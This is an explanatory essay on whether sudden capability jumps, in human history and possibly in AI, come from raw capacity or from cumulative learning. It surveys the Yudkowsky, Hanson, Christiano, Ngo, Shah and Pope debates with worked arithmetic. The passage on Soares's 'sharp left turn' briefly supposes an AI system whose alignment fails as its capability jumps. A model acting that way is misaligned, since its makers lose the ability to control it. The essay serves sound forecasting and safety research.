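# Do sudden capability gains come from changes in the learning process or from raw capacity?

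## What would it mean for a sudden gain to come from the learning process?

A sudden capability gain is a rise in what a species, a society or an AI system can do that is much faster than expected from its earlier record. Capability here means measured performance, such as which tools a people can make, how far they can travel or which problems a program can solve. The best-known example is the rise of the human species, and AI forecasters disagree about what it shows.

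People made stone tools a hundred thousand years ago and make nuclear weapons today, even though the human brain seems hardly to have changed in that time. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that people back then already had roughly modern anatomy and intelligence.

A sudden gain could come from raw capacity or from the learning process. Raw capacity is the power of a single learner. For an animal, that means the size or quality of its brain; for an AI model, it means the model's size and its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The learning process is how effort and experience turn into lasting improvement, including what survives and who inherits it.

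### A learner that loses everything

Suppose a learner gains 1 unit of knowledge a year and loses all of it every 20 years, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. It never holds more than 20 units. If it learns twice as fast, that limit rises to 40. If it still gains 1 unit a year but stops losing what it has learned, there is no limit, and after 200 years it holds 200 units.

| Learner | Record by year 20 | Record by year 40 | Record by year 200 |
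|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year, loses all every 20 years | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 units a year, loses all every 20 years | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 unit a year, keeps all | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 2 units a year, keeps all | 40 | 80 | 400 |

A learner with speed *r* that loses everything every *T* years can never hold more than *r* × *T*. Raising *r* increases that limit once, but ending the losses removes it, because the learner then holds *r* × *t* after *t* years, for any *t*.

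For the first 20 years, nobody could tell which learner will keep its knowledge and which will lose it. The one that keeps its knowledge also has a weaker record than the faster, forgetful learner until year 40. So the change that matters more in the long run can look less impressive early on.

The effects of the two causes also multiply. Doubling the speed gives a learner with resets 20 extra units, but by year 200 it gives a learner without them 200. A difference in capacity that mattered little for ages can therefore matter a great deal once knowledge starts to accumulate. So even if cleverer people contribute far more to science today, better brains did not necessarily set off the human rise.

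In real cases, the reset is only partial, because human generations pass on some of what they know and lose the rest. Ending the reset may also require a better learner. If only a certain kind of brain can teach or talk, then a gain in capacity removes the bottleneck, and both explanations are partly right.

### What counts as a discontinuity

The research group AI Impacts measures how sudden a gain is by counting how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

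It applied the measure to 38 technological trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20. Ten events produced a large discontinuity that also clearly broke with the earlier trend. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in the ImageNet image-labelling contest up to 2012, contained a discontinuity of more than ten years. Both series end before the large language models of the 2020s, so they provide little evidence about those models.

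Gains that look alike on a chart can have different structures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2020) describes cases that show the difference.

Nuclear weapons were a jump in level. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had around 4,500 times its power. They used a newly discovered physical process, and steady improvement in chemical explosives would never have reached that power.

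The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liners. The speed and range of aeroplanes had both been growing for years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Gradual growth produced an abrupt result when it crossed a threshold. Raw capacity could produce a sudden gain in the same way if brains grew slowly until they were just good enough for something like language.

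Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1987, one material put the record temperature for superconductivity 140 years ahead of trend, but the important change was a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and according to AI Impacts, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year from then on. Book production in Western Europe is a purer case of a change in rate. Its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press, while Grace reports that the jump in output around that date was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries.

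Ending the reset in the worked example also changes the rate, without causing a sudden jump. The learner keeps the 20 units it would normally have lost on the day of the reset, and a year later it has 21.

The shape of a gain doesn't point to a single cause. A capacity threshold can set off a change of rate, and jumps and changes of rate tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. A better way to separate the two explanations is to see whether capability keeps climbing after capacity has stopped growing.

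The measure also depends on what the observer expected. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against a linear or exponential trend in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever faster and approaches infinity at a definite date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. A nearly flat trend has the opposite effect and exaggerates the gain. Suppose the learner's record had been rising by 0.01 units a year before the resets ended. Its first full unit of new progress would then count as a century's worth, even though the learner is working no faster than before.

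### Fast on which clock?

A span of 100,000 years is 5,000 generations at 20 years each, or more than a thousand human lifetimes. This is a short time for evolution, and the rise of humans within it looks sudden.

The rise in airspeed can be correctly described as sudden or as mostly gradual, depending on the timescale. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), lists airspeed among the measures on which humans "sharply kinked" the curves that natural selection had produced. On an evolutionary timescale, all of powered flight fits into an instant. But AI Impacts looked at airspeed records year by year from 1903 to 1976 and found only one discontinuity of more than ten years, a 19-year one in 1956.

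For AI, the natural ways to measure the speed of a gain are in training steps and in calendar time. A gain that arrived within a single training run would be sudden by any standard in use. Byrnes expects a big transition but would bet on a more gradual one, taking perhaps a couple of years. That would be fast compared with the history of the field, but it would leave some time to notice and respond.

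### Outer and inner optimisation

Much of the debate uses two terms from machine learning, outer optimisation and inner optimisation. Optimisation is a search for something better through repeated changes. Outer optimisation is a slow process that shapes a faster learner, and inner optimisation is the learning that the faster learner then does. In the standard example, evolution is the outer process, which changes a species' genes a little in each generation. The inner process is the learning that the brain built by those genes does during an animal's lifetime.

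Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws on this picture in his forecast of a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system will begin to perform well far outside the situations it met in training, and will master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific practice in them. The full idea also includes the system's alignment (its tendency to do what its makers intended) failing at the same moment, but only the rise in capability is at issue here. Soares does not mean an AI that rewrites itself. He points out that humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

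The way developers train a language model helps show where AI might have an outer and an inner process. A model consists of a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word fragment in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming well because a program can often check the answer.

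After training, developers normally freeze the model's weights. The model can still learn from the text in its context window, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless an outside system saves it.

Raw capacity and the learning process are harder to separate here than in the worked example. A new training method belongs to the learning process, but its main benefit is often to make extra compute worth buying.

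Human evolution can be compared to AI development in two ways, and people who argue about the comparison do not always have the same one in mind. The first compares evolution to training. Gradient descent is the slow outer process, and the worry is that it will produce a faster learner inside the model, as evolution produced brains. Byrnes prefers the second, which compares the genome to the code that developers write, and a person's learning within a lifetime to the whole of a model's training. Evolution then corresponds, if to anything, to the developers' search for better designs and settings.

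Where to look for a reset depends on which analogy we use for training. If training is like evolution, the reset comes at the end of each session, when the context window empties and the model loses what it learned there. If training is like a lifetime, the reset happens when developers discard a trained model and start its successor from random weights. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) described starting over this way as normal practice for each new AI.

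### Why forecasters care

If raw capacity explains why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees, AI developers who keep adding compute might at some point see a similar jump. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, so a fairly small difference in brains would have produced a huge difference in results. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability) describes two versions of this argument. In "hominid variation", the short evolutionary distance between humans and other hominids is evidence for a jump in returns somewhere near the human level. "Brain scaling" adds the premise that brain size was the main difference, which implies that more hardware should bring disproportionately better AI.

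The group finds both weak, though it leaves the question open. Evolution was not selecting for the things at which humans now excel, so a late burst of progress in them need not mean that intelligence itself jumped. Humans may also owe their success much more to what groups can do with innovations such as language than to individual brilliance. The group's third objection is that if more hardware were a cheap route to outsized gains, developers would already be using as much of it as they could, leaving none unused to cause a surprise. This last objection seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that developers can see the gains coming. They might not if the gains depend on reaching a threshold. Extra range, for example, did not improve the Atlantic record until it was enough for a crossing.

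The group would change its mind if there were evidence that individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and that this explains human success more than a new ability to share innovations does. Soares mentions the cultural explanation among the replies he usually hears and declines to argue the matter further.

If humans' sudden gain in capability came from the removal of a bottleneck, human history is not by itself a reason to think that more compute will produce a similar gain in AI. Pope and Byrnes disagree about whether AI development has a similar bottleneck. Pope thinks it has nothing comparable, while Byrnes thinks AI systems still lack something that lets people keep improving by their own efforts.

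This second possibility is not necessarily more reassuring, because it may be harder to monitor. Growth in compute is fairly easy to watch, since it takes chips, power and money. A change in what a system keeps might need little of any of them. In the worked example, the learner's speed is the same the day before the losses stop and the day after, so a forecaster who tracked only speed would have had no warning.

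## Did better brains cause the human leap?

The simplest explanation for the human rise is that people have better brains than other animals. Its best-known defender in the AI debate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares works. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small insights from a large community. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and Yudkowsky's technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

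### A small change with a huge result

Yudkowsky's argument starts with chimpanzees, whose ancestors split from ours only a few million years ago. Human brains are three to four times as large as theirs, but researchers know of few differences in basic design. Natural selection had little time to make many, because it could add only a limited number of genes in that period. Yet humans have traveled to the Moon, and chimpanzees have achieved nothing close to that. Yudkowsky concludes that somewhere between the two brains, a modest improvement produces an enormous gain in ability.

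In a long online debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a brain nearly as good as ours in design can have far less effect on the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He gave rough numbers for chimpanzees, which he said have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the figures only illustrate his claim.

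A second part of the argument is that human brains are useful far beyond the tasks that shaped them. Selection shaped them for jobs like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet people could also use them to build nuclear plants. Soares makes the same point about the Moon landing, which humans achieved without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He thinks this is because learners can pick up the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so a learner pushed hard on almost any of them tends to develop general ability. That would explain how natural selection produced general ability without foresight.

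Yudkowsky describes the method of "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" as using a historical observation to put a lower bound on the curve that relates inputs to outputs. In the human case, the input was at most a few million years of ordinary selection and a rough tripling of brain size, and the output was civilisation. Returns on that stretch of the curve must have been at least high enough to produce civilisation from those inputs. This holds only if the brain changes were the main input. If centuries of stored knowledge were another large input, the curve for brains alone could be much flatter.

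"Better brains" can mean bigger ones, as in the brain-scaling argument, or better-designed ones, in which case a leap in AI depends on an insight. Yudkowsky leans towards design. In one of his sketches, chimpanzees already have perception, a library of concepts, memory for events and practical skills, and humans add some capacity for reflection. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he doubted that a much bigger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would simply match a human.

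He does expect size to matter a great deal once the right design exists. He says human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas the owner of a working artificial brain could make one 100 times larger by buying 100 times as many processors. The AI leap could then be faster than the human one. It would also require that intelligence well beyond a human's be physically possible. *Humanity's Special Power*, the opening chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses whether intelligence has a practical ceiling.

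### What the neuron counts prove

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has made the size comparison firmer by estimating how many neurons different brains contain. She estimates that the human brain has about 86 billion and the chimpanzee brain about 28 billion.

| | Human | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 1,350 cm³ | about 400 cm³ |
| Neurons | about 86 billion | about 28 billion |
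| Length of childhood | 15 to 20 years | 5 to 7 years |

Among primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain size. Humans have about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate with a brain as large as ours, which is why the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

The neuron counts partly support the capacity reading. The physical difference is one of degree, about threefold, so nobody has to suppose a new kind of brain to explain what people can do. But the counts don't measure how neurons connect. Two brains with the same number of neurons could differ in the circuits that matter for speech or imitation, so the counts don't rule out an important change in design.

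Neuron counts don't show that extra neurons caused the human leap. People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but the gap in achievement is far larger. Capability might rise much faster than neuron count in this range, or something else might have multiplied a fairly modest advantage. Neuron counts are consistent with both explanations. Brain size alone can't be enough either, since elephants have bigger brains than people.

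The Moon comparison also sets an animal that has learned what it could in one life, with a little help from its group, against a society of specialists with textbooks. No single human brain could get to the Moon, so the gap between the two species' achievements must overstate the gap between their brains, though we can't tell from this by how much.

The human brain's energy use is a better clue that capacity mattered. The brain takes about 20% of the body's energy, and selection would have been unlikely to favour such a demanding organ unless it helped its owners survive or reproduce. But a bigger brain may have helped people work out more for themselves, or it may have helped them pick up what others already knew. The longer childhood is ambiguous in the same way, because it gives children more time both to learn on their own and to be taught.

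### Evolution was selecting for something else

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that humans pulled away from chimpanzees abruptly, but denies that this tells us much about AI. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. The skills that help a chimpanzee leave offspring overlap only slightly with those that later gave humans their huge advantage. When nobody has been working on something, easy improvements are often still available. A simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at building up knowledge, but nothing in particular would have led selection to produce it.

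Selection can also change direction. As a species and its surroundings change, a skill that once brought little benefit may start to bring a lot, and traits that had been drifting can then improve fast. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, even when a skill would greatly benefit the group. An animal that passes on what it knows gives most of the benefit to its neighbours and has hardly any extra offspring as a result.

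According to Christiano, none of this applies to AI developers, because they want useful systems from the start. If some general ability makes systems more useful, developers will look for it early, accept a crude version, and improve it step by step. So before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already has large effects.

He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, it takes more than 23 years. His "slow" takeoff would therefore still be faster than anything in modern economic history. He has put the chance of a faster takeoff at about 30%.

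Christiano also argues that the prior probability of his story limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose that before looking at the record, you gave his story a probability *p*, and that, if true, it would have produced a leap whether or not intelligence comes in jumps. Then the human leap had at least a probability *p* of happening even if intelligence improves smoothly. Seeing the leap can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence comes in jumps by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one half, odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) can rise no higher than 1 to 2 (33%). If *p* is one tenth, the same odds could rise as high as 10 to 4 (71%). The limit is therefore weak if the story was implausible beforehand, and Yudkowsky complains that people tend to be generous with theories that explain away an awkward case.

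Christiano doesn't say which small change caused the leap. It could have been a change in how well people think or in how well they learn from one another, and he lists both science and cultural accumulation among the skills that evolution had not selected for. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what the leap implies for AI, but his argument is compatible with almost any account of how the brain changed.

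### Would developers miss something simple?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims, both of which must be true for it to hold. The first is that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gave a 50% chance. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems, which he gave a 30% chance. He warned that both claims were hard to define precisely enough to settle.

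On the first question, he starts from the observation that chimpanzees have pretty good general cognitive skills and pretty good social skills, but very little in the way of language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations:

- Advanced cultural skills aren't much use to a species until its other abilities are good enough (40%).
- They would be useful, but selection doesn't favour them directly (45%).
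- They are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Only the lack of direct selection really supports Christiano's argument. If culture abruptly becomes useful as other abilities improve, there is a genuine threshold, and AI might have one too. If cultural skills depend on complex earlier ones, AI developers might find that an important ability suddenly becomes easy to add once its prerequisites are in place.

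Ngo raised an objection to the explanation he favoured. The obvious reason selection might neglect culture is that speakers gain little by informing listeners, who may not return the favour. But animals have overcome that obstacle in other kinds of altruism, often by helping relatives first. If sharing knowledge would have helped chimpanzees so much, it is odd that it did not begin the same way. Ngo's estimate stayed up because he could imagine breeders giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills in a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

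He was more sceptical about the second question, and the history of AI gives him some reason to be. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critical study of simple neural networks, most of the field dismissed an approach that now dominates it. An oversight like that may matter more as computing power grows. If good ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing makes up for a missed idea. If each makes the other more valuable, finding the idea later produces a bigger jump in capability. Ngo guessed that AI used to be in the first situation and was moving into the second.

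Developers may also be unable to optimise directly for the abilities they want. They can train a model to reduce its error on a measurable task and hope that wider ability follows, as happened with GPT-3. This is fairly similar to what evolution did, however clear the developers' intentions are.

A commenter calculated that Ngo's two numbers implied about an 85% chance that Christiano's argument fails, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he was criticising a rebuttal to one piece of support for a larger claim. He thought that people this many steps into an argument have left out most of what matters and can't be sure they are still discussing the right thing.

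Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to the questions. He answered that simple changes could of course make a chimpanzee much better at accumulating culture, since otherwise humans would hardly have evolved. The important question, he thought, was whether we should expect human developers to miss such changes in AI, and he did not think the answer depended on how clever developers are. He would expect fairly continuous progress even if they searched as blindly as evolution does, as long as they kept choosing systems for their usefulness.

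Shah illustrated this with a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity better. Years of physics make the algebra easy, so somebody who measured only algebra would see a sudden jump. It would be strange to attribute that jump to an oversight in how the physicist learned algebra, because the physicist hadn't been trying to learn it until then. Shah says that evolution likewise did not overlook culture. He asked Ngo whether a monkey with a slight gift for culture would have more children, since selection would favor the gift only if it did.

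Ngo proposed a cleaner thought experiment, in which breeders select the monkeys in each generation that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, and asked whether the monkeys' rise would be much smoother than ours. Shah thought it would be, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence or culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like ours.

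Shah's argument about evolution seems stronger to me, but his conclusion about AI depends on whether selection happens in the market or during training. Companies and customers choose finished systems for their usefulness, but a training run selects for a score. If the score doesn't track usefulness, a system could suddenly acquire a valuable ability that nobody was measuring. Christiano accepts that this happens within individual training runs but says it doesn't happen to the field as a whole. His claim about the field is plausible as long as many groups are training many systems and comparing them often.

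### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim directly for generality, since evolution didn't select for generality for its own sake in either chimpanzees or humans. But whatever the reason evolution produced humans, if a few extra genes turned an animal that did well at chimpanzee tasks into one that could master physics, then designs with that property exist, and an AI developer could come across one too.

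Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance by setting the human leap aside because it happened under different conditions, then going back to smooth progress as the default. He asks what kind of AI would produce the four-year doubling. It would have to be general enough to transform the economy but unable to improve itself. Regulators and businesses would have to let it transform the economy, and nobody could build anything more general for four years. He finds these conditions oddly specific for a default.

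Yudkowsky expects abruptness mainly because smooth causes can have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 rounds it has about 45 if the factor is 0.999 and about 22 billion if the factor is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement in AI could work like this, so that a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month, or by an hour.

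Christiano replies that if one system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would have gone first. The arithmetic of the nuclear pile partly supports him, because growth just above the threshold is slow. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles in about 700 rounds, but at 1.0001 it takes about 7,000. Whether anybody has time to notice depends on how long a round lasts and how quickly the factor is rising, and we can't learn either number for AI from the human leap.

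In a later session, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed an analogy with running speed. Yudkowsky imagined an investor in animals, long ago, who wants the fastest runner. This investor has no interest in general intelligence because, until very late, improving a cheetah's muscles and tendons takes less effort than developing enough intelligence to build a car. Even a far-sighted investor might have passed over humans. Christiano answered that people are very good at breeding animals, so intelligence could have helped produce faster cheetahs long before it produced cars. He said developers will likewise use early AI to help with the work they are already doing.

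The cheetah example shows that someone can track a sensible measure for a long time and miss the ability that will eventually lead to better results on it. Christiano explains why this should be harder in AI, where the people improving specialised systems can also use general ones. Much then depends on how good an AI has to be before it helps at all.

Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had once found the human precedent fairly compelling, but that the details had made it less so. The human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift, which he didn't expect AI training to repeat. Yudkowsky replied that if human history contained a threshold in communication or culture, we should expect some other odd threshold in the history of AI, which looks simple only because nobody has lived through it yet. Ngo countered that people will do whatever AI systems can't. Early humans had no cleverer species to learn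 from, and he thinks they would have developed more gradually if they had.

### What each reading predicts about timing

For AI, Christiano expects visible acceleration. He suggests that once AI has doubled the speed of the whole research effort, successive doublings might take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Those intervals never add up to more than two years, so a continuous process can still become hard to control very soon. Ngo considers both men's scenarios much faster than any mainstream view.

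Yudkowsky expects world output to stay roughly on trend until AI breaks away from it, because regulation and slow adoption will hold back the effects of weaker systems. That makes his view hard to test early. When he and Christiano returned to the subject, he claimed to know that above some sufficiently high level, things take off as humans did from earlier hominids. He was a little more definite with Ngo, saying he thought it would be weird to spend a long time with AI systems that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies but were still not much good at science.

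Converting human dates into AI dates doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the conversion used. Yudkowsky bases his month on the last 10,000 years being what he calls an eyeblink in evolutionary time. If the roughly six million years since the split from chimpanzees correspond to ten years of AI research, 10,000 years correspond to about six days. But if a human lifetime corresponds to one training run, they correspond to more than a hundred successive runs.

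The human past offers better tests. If better brains were enough, achievement should have risen when brains improved or soon after, and peoples with equally good brains should have advanced at broadly similar rates. Yudkowsky allows for some delay, since he accepts that people also needed inventions such as writing and science, which required no new changes to the brain. But a delay of even 20,000 years would mean that a thousand generations had the necessary brains and did not advance rapidly, and brain quality alone could not explain the delay.

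Christiano's account predicts that cultural skills hardly improved for a long period, then improved fairly steadily once selection began to favour them. Intermediate species should then have had intermediate achievements. Yudkowsky expects these species to have achieved little despite being nearly human. Neither argument explains why a people would lose skills while their brains stayed the same. If the record contains such losses, part of the cause must be what people pass on to one another.

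## How does the argument from cultural transmission work?

A second explanation of the human rise is that people could keep what they learned and build on it, while other animals had to start again in every generation. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, came to hold this view. He stated it most clearly in a July 2011 post, after the two had debated again in person: "The key human advantage was accumulating insights via culture." The post also appears in the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

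In 2008 he had been more cautious. He granted that protohumans had "stumbled on key brain innovations", which chimpanzees couldn't acquire because useful genes rarely cross between species. He added that innovations among humans had also spread by imitation and communication. He said he didn't know enough to comment on how the first humans arose.

By 2011 he thought human dominance required no big advance in brain design. Chimpanzees have some culture, but too little. Language made human culture more precise and easier to carry around, and people had more use for it because they had free hands and ranged more widely. He also thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support.

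As part of his evidence, he argued that whatever first set humans apart raised the rate at which their population could grow, though it did not immediately let them support a larger one. He saw the same pattern in farming and industry, and concluded that all three changes came from better ways of spreading innovations. The pattern fits a learner that has stopped losing what it knows, but it would also fit a brain that was better at inventing things, provided people already kept their inventions.

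Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that chimpanzees can't work as scientists. Hanson replied that they can't hold the simplest human jobs either, though they seem clever enough for some of them. He argued that this is because people have domesticated very few species, and most animals refuse to take orders. If he is right, a chimpanzee's failure to fit into human society is poor evidence about how well it thinks.

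Yudkowsky had described the reset himself in June 2008, when he wrote that a cat's brain learns all its life but that the information is lost when the cat dies, so cat brains have had little cumulative effect on the world. He said that humans differ partly because they pass on skills through language and writing, but he objected to taking the brain for granted. His example was the advice to test ideas by experiment, which has been very useful to people but, he implied, would not get chimpanzees far. Both men therefore accept that accumulation mattered, but Yudkowsky gives more of the credit to the brain that made it possible.

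### Pope's argument, premise by premise

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, used the cultural explanation in an argument about AI forecasts. In the section *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* of his 2023 post, he compares a generation of ordinary animals with a generation of humans.

The argument starts with animals, which lose everything they have learned when they die. A generation goes through many billions of small learning steps but passes on only its genes, and selection has shifted the mix of those genes very slightly.

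This premise is too strong. Many animals learn from one another, and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that we don't know which human innovation made the difference.

Pope says that in humans, culture passes a fraction of each generation's learning to the next. He compares this to distillation, in which developers train one AI model on the outputs of another. Parents and teachers supply examples and instructions that are better to learn from than raw experience. Children therefore learn more in their own years of learning, and they also inherit some knowledge directly.

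His remaining premise is that brains learn far faster than species evolve. Once a small part of what brains learned could pass to the next generation, capability began to rise at the speed of learning rather than the speed of genetic evolution. Pope says that any process built like this would "necessarily" leap in capability once its learners could build on their predecessors' progress.

He also thinks our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew or became more efficient, but that this didn't matter much until culture could store the results.

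The word "necessarily" is too strong, because learners first have to become able to pass things on, and Pope doesn't explain how our ancestors did. Suppose a modest change in the brain gave people language. Yudkowsky could then say that a small improvement in brains produced a huge gain, as he had claimed. Pope could reply that the gain was huge only because so much learning had been going to waste, and that its size depended hardly at all on the size of the change in the brain. For AI, Yudkowsky's description leads us to ask whether another small improvement in design could have such an effect, while Pope's leads us to ask how much learning is still going to waste.

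### How much faster is culture than evolution?

Pope supports the claim about speed with a short calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.26 billion over a 20-year generation (about 631 million seconds), which Pope gives as roughly 1.2 billion. Evolution makes one update in the same time. If humanity permanently keeps 1/10,000 of what each generation learns, culture gains about 126,000 updates' worth per generation, which is the basis for Pope's figure of "~100,000 times faster".

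He calls the estimate of two updates per second conservative, and he thinks a brain update probably gathers more information than a step of evolution. But the fraction of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the calculation counts all steps equally, so a tiny correction to someone's balance counts as much as a genetic change that protects a population from a disease.

A fairer comparison would use information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Let *b* be the lasting knowledge, in bits, that an average update leaves behind, *k* the fraction that joins the permanent stock, and *s* the number of bits that selection adds to the genome in a generation. Culture is then faster than selection by a factor of

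1.26 billion × *b* × *k* / *s*

We can roughly estimate *s* from the fraction of offspring that go on to breed. If half do, and which half depends only on their genes, selection provides one bit of information. If only one in 16 breeds, it provides four bits. The actual figure is lower because many animals die for reasons unrelated to their genes. These bits are also divided among traits. Yudkowsky points out that when an animal breeds because of one adaptation, less variation is left for selection to act on for another.

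Sexual reproduction could make the total across a whole genome much larger than a few bits, because it keeps reshuffling genes into new combinations and so lets selection improve many of them at once. A generous figure might be 10,000 bits. The theory is easy to get wrong. Yudkowsky, who cites the biologist George Williams for the idea that selection can maintain only a limited amount of information against decay, admits that he made mistakes in explaining it.

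The table shows what happens to Pope's ratio as these assumptions change. All the values are illustrative.

| Lasting bits per update | Fraction kept | Bits from selection per generation | Culture compared with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 12.6 million times faster |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 126,000 times faster |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 13 times faster |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 126 times faster |
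| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 80 times slower |

If each update and each generation adds one bit, the ratio is the same as Pope's. Culture is faster than evolution under most of these assumptions, but slower if updates leave little lasting information and selection is very efficient. The calculation therefore can't prove that culture had to be faster, let alone by how much.

Much of what people learn, such as how to walk or which plants grow near home, is the same for everyone and adds nothing to the group's shared knowledge. The 1 in 10,000 therefore has to mean discoveries that are new to the group, which is a much stricter requirement than passing something on to a child. But the calculation follows only one brain, and a thousand people who each discovered something different would add a thousand times as much.

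The products of the two processes are better evidence for the difference in speed. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to create a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. This is good evidence that brains and culture together are much faster than selection, but it is little evidence about brains alone, because the programmer relies on programming methods that other people invented.

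Even if culture is much faster than evolution, it need not speed up over time. At 126,000 bits per generation, each generation adds about six pages of plain text. After 5,000 generations, or 100,000 years, the total would be roughly 150 books, still growing at the same rate. Pope's argument for an explosion also requires that knowledge make further learning easier. His comparison with distillation supplies this premise, which is plausible because someone who can already count will learn to navigate sooner, but his calculation doesn't include it.

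The calculation also assumes that nothing leaves the permanent stock. Suppose each generation adds an amount *g* but fails to pass on a fraction *q* of what its predecessors knew. Even if culture is far faster than evolution at first, its growth stops when losses equal additions, at a total of *g*/*q*. If a tenth is lost each time, the stock can never exceed ten generations' worth of additions, and if a hundredth is lost, the limit is a hundred generations' worth.

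### From the human leap to AI

Pope argues that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then human evolution gives us no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

For the second condition, Pope says that to repeat evolution's history, a developer would have to deliberately build an inner learner, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process received, and let it run without supervision. He thinks nobody would choose this, even if they cared only about capability, because it wastes so much compute. Developers get better results by putting most of their compute into one large training run.

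Pope cites experiments in meta-learning, where an outer process trains a model to be good at learning new tasks. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's compute, and even after removing the loop altogether. Pope concludes that a gap of several orders of magnitude between the two loops isn't plausible. These results suggest that putting most of the compute in the inner loop was inefficient on the tasks people had tried by 2023, but they don't rule out that it would work well on very different tasks. Pope accepts that developers train each new model from scratch, but he doubts that reusing old models would produce a gain as large as the one humans got from cultural transmission. Others in the debate disagree with him about this.

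Pope later restated his claim in terms of probability, in a reply to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Let G be the hypothesis that there are general features of optimisation that produce sudden gains in many settings, AI included. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, gives the effect of observing the human leap:

odds of G after = odds of G before × P(leap if G is true) / P(leap if G is false)

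As Pope understands Soares, the probability of the leap is close to 1 if G is true and close to 0 if G is false, so the leap is very strong evidence for G. Pope thinks the probability is also close to 1 if G is false. In his view, most of what each animal learned was lost when it died, and a leap was bound to follow once humans could pass on what they learned.

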